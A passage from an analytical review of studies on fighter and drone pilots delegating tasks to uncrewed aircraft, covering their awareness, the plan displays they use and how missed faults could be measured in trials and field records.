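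The 59 responses came from only five people, so they are weak evidence about pilots in general. The differences are also small in practical terms, since an extra third of a second to find a drone matters very little if the pilot thinks to look for it. The pilots did not have to think of this themselves, because they learned from the message when to look and what to look for.

The gaze recordings are more informative than the times. Pilots who knew a drone's position looked at it almost at once. Others first looked at the wrong drone, which tended to be one they had dealt with recently, and then corrected themselves. In one recording, a pilot looking for the drone called White glanced at three other places on the map before finding it, all within half a second.

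This is consistent with the concern that delegation draws attention to the vehicle that has just received an instruction and away from the others. Shillig and colleagues describe the tendency but give no count, so its size is unknown.

The experiment is also a weak test of delegation because the pilots did not decide what the drones should do. They entered instructions, such as "White Attack V9", that appeared on a side screen. They therefore had no need to form a plan, which is the step that advocates of delegation expect to improve awareness. The same setup would make it easy to compare delegation with fixed automation. Software could carry out the same 44 tasks while a second group of pilots read the same messages and watched the same map. If the second group found the drones just as quickly, entering the commands would have added nothing to the first group's knowledge of where the drones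 were.

### Choosing between the software's plans

In other German work, the pilot has more to decide. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, distinguish tasking, teaming and swarming as ways to control several uncrewed vehicles, and combine them in one planner. They tested the approach they considered most promising with expert pilots of the German Air Force. Such pilots are well qualified to judge whether the design suits their work, but testing it without a comparison cannot show that it keeps pilots more aware than the alternatives would.

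*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display developed at the German Aerospace Center for a fighter pilot accompanied by several drones. Planning software proposes complete mission plans, and the pilot supervises the current plan, chooses between alternatives and can change a proposal. In the paper's example, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when a missile battery appears near the runway. The software marks the current plan as failing and shows two replacements side by side.

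For each plan, the display shows an expected success rate, then how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is, and then icons for matters such as timing and danger to the drones. An icon stays grey when all is well and turns yellow or red when something deviates, and the pilot can click it for details. This is meant to let a busy pilot spot a problem quickly without reading everything.

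The summary figure may be easy to misread. The example plan has 60 per cent compliance, 80 per cent risk and 40 per cent expected success. Ernst and colleagues explain that the two lower figures combine to give the top one, and the example fits a simple average of compliance and freedom from risk:

$$\frac{60 + (100 - 80)}{2} = 40$$

If the software calculates the top figure this way, the figure is not the probability of mission success. A plan with 40 per cent compliance and 60 per cent risk would also score 40, though it would achieve less and endanger fewer drones. The pilot can see both components under the total, which makes a misreading less likely, but a pilot in a hurry might compare only the totals.

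A display that highlights deviations also depends on the software to recognise them. If the planner has an outdated position for the missile battery, every icon may stay grey while the drones fly towards the battery. A pilot who has learned that grey means safe then has little reason to open the details, like Skitka's students when their aid gave no alert. In earlier simulations, airline and drone pilots using this kind of display accurately identified abnormal states and rated the display as clear. Those results are good evidence only about problems the display marks.

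Ernst and colleagues plan to evaluate the display with fighter pilots next. A useful test would be to give the pilots two plans, one with an error that no icon shows, and count how many pilots find it before choosing. Some pilots would first write their own plan. If they find the error more often than pilots who only choose between the software's proposals, forming the plan probably matters more than making the final choice.

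Their design also follows advice that does not fit well with the case for delegation. They cite Hocraffer and Nam's 2017 review of 27 papers on interfaces for drone swarms, which linked more automation to better awareness and lower workload, and recommended against switching tasks often. An operator who instructs each drone in detail switches tasks often. Calling one play for the whole group avoids this, but requires less thought about what each drone will do.

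### Faults nobody scripted

Live trials could provide what these studies lack, but a short one probably won't. Suppose that each drone develops a serious unplanned fault once in 200 hours of flight on average, and that a demonstration keeps four drones in the air for three hours. The probability of seeing no such fault at all is

$$e^{-12/200} \approx 0.94$$

In that case, the operator will have had no faults to miss. The comparison of detection rates worked out earlier needs about 130 independent observations, and a unit would have to fly some 26,000 hours to observe that many faults. Four drones flying six hours a day each would take about three years. Several units could share their records, but many of the observations would still come from a handful of operators.

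During a trial, a developer standing behind the operator may point out a fault before she has had time to find it, or a safety pilot may take over a live aircraft as soon as it drifts. Both should step in, but the evaluator then cannot count the fault as either detected or missed. The evaluator could at least note how long the fault had lasted by then and whether the operator had looked at the vehicle.

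Outside a trial, operators report only the faults they notice. To estimate what share they miss, a unit could have an engineer search the flight recordings independently. If she finds 20 faults and the operators had reported 8 of them, the operators caught an estimated 40 per cent of all faults. The true figure is probably lower, because conspicuous faults are easier for both the engineer and the operators to find.

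Field records would be especially useful for studying long quiet periods. Most of the laboratory missions lasted 5 to 40 minutes and kept people busy, whereas a drone patrol may be uneventful all afternoon. An operator who calls a play at noon may spend the next three hours watching without giving another instruction. Control stations can record the time of every command, so researchers could check whether operators catch fewer faults as the time since their last instruction grows, and whether operators of fixed automation do any worse on equally quiet patrols.
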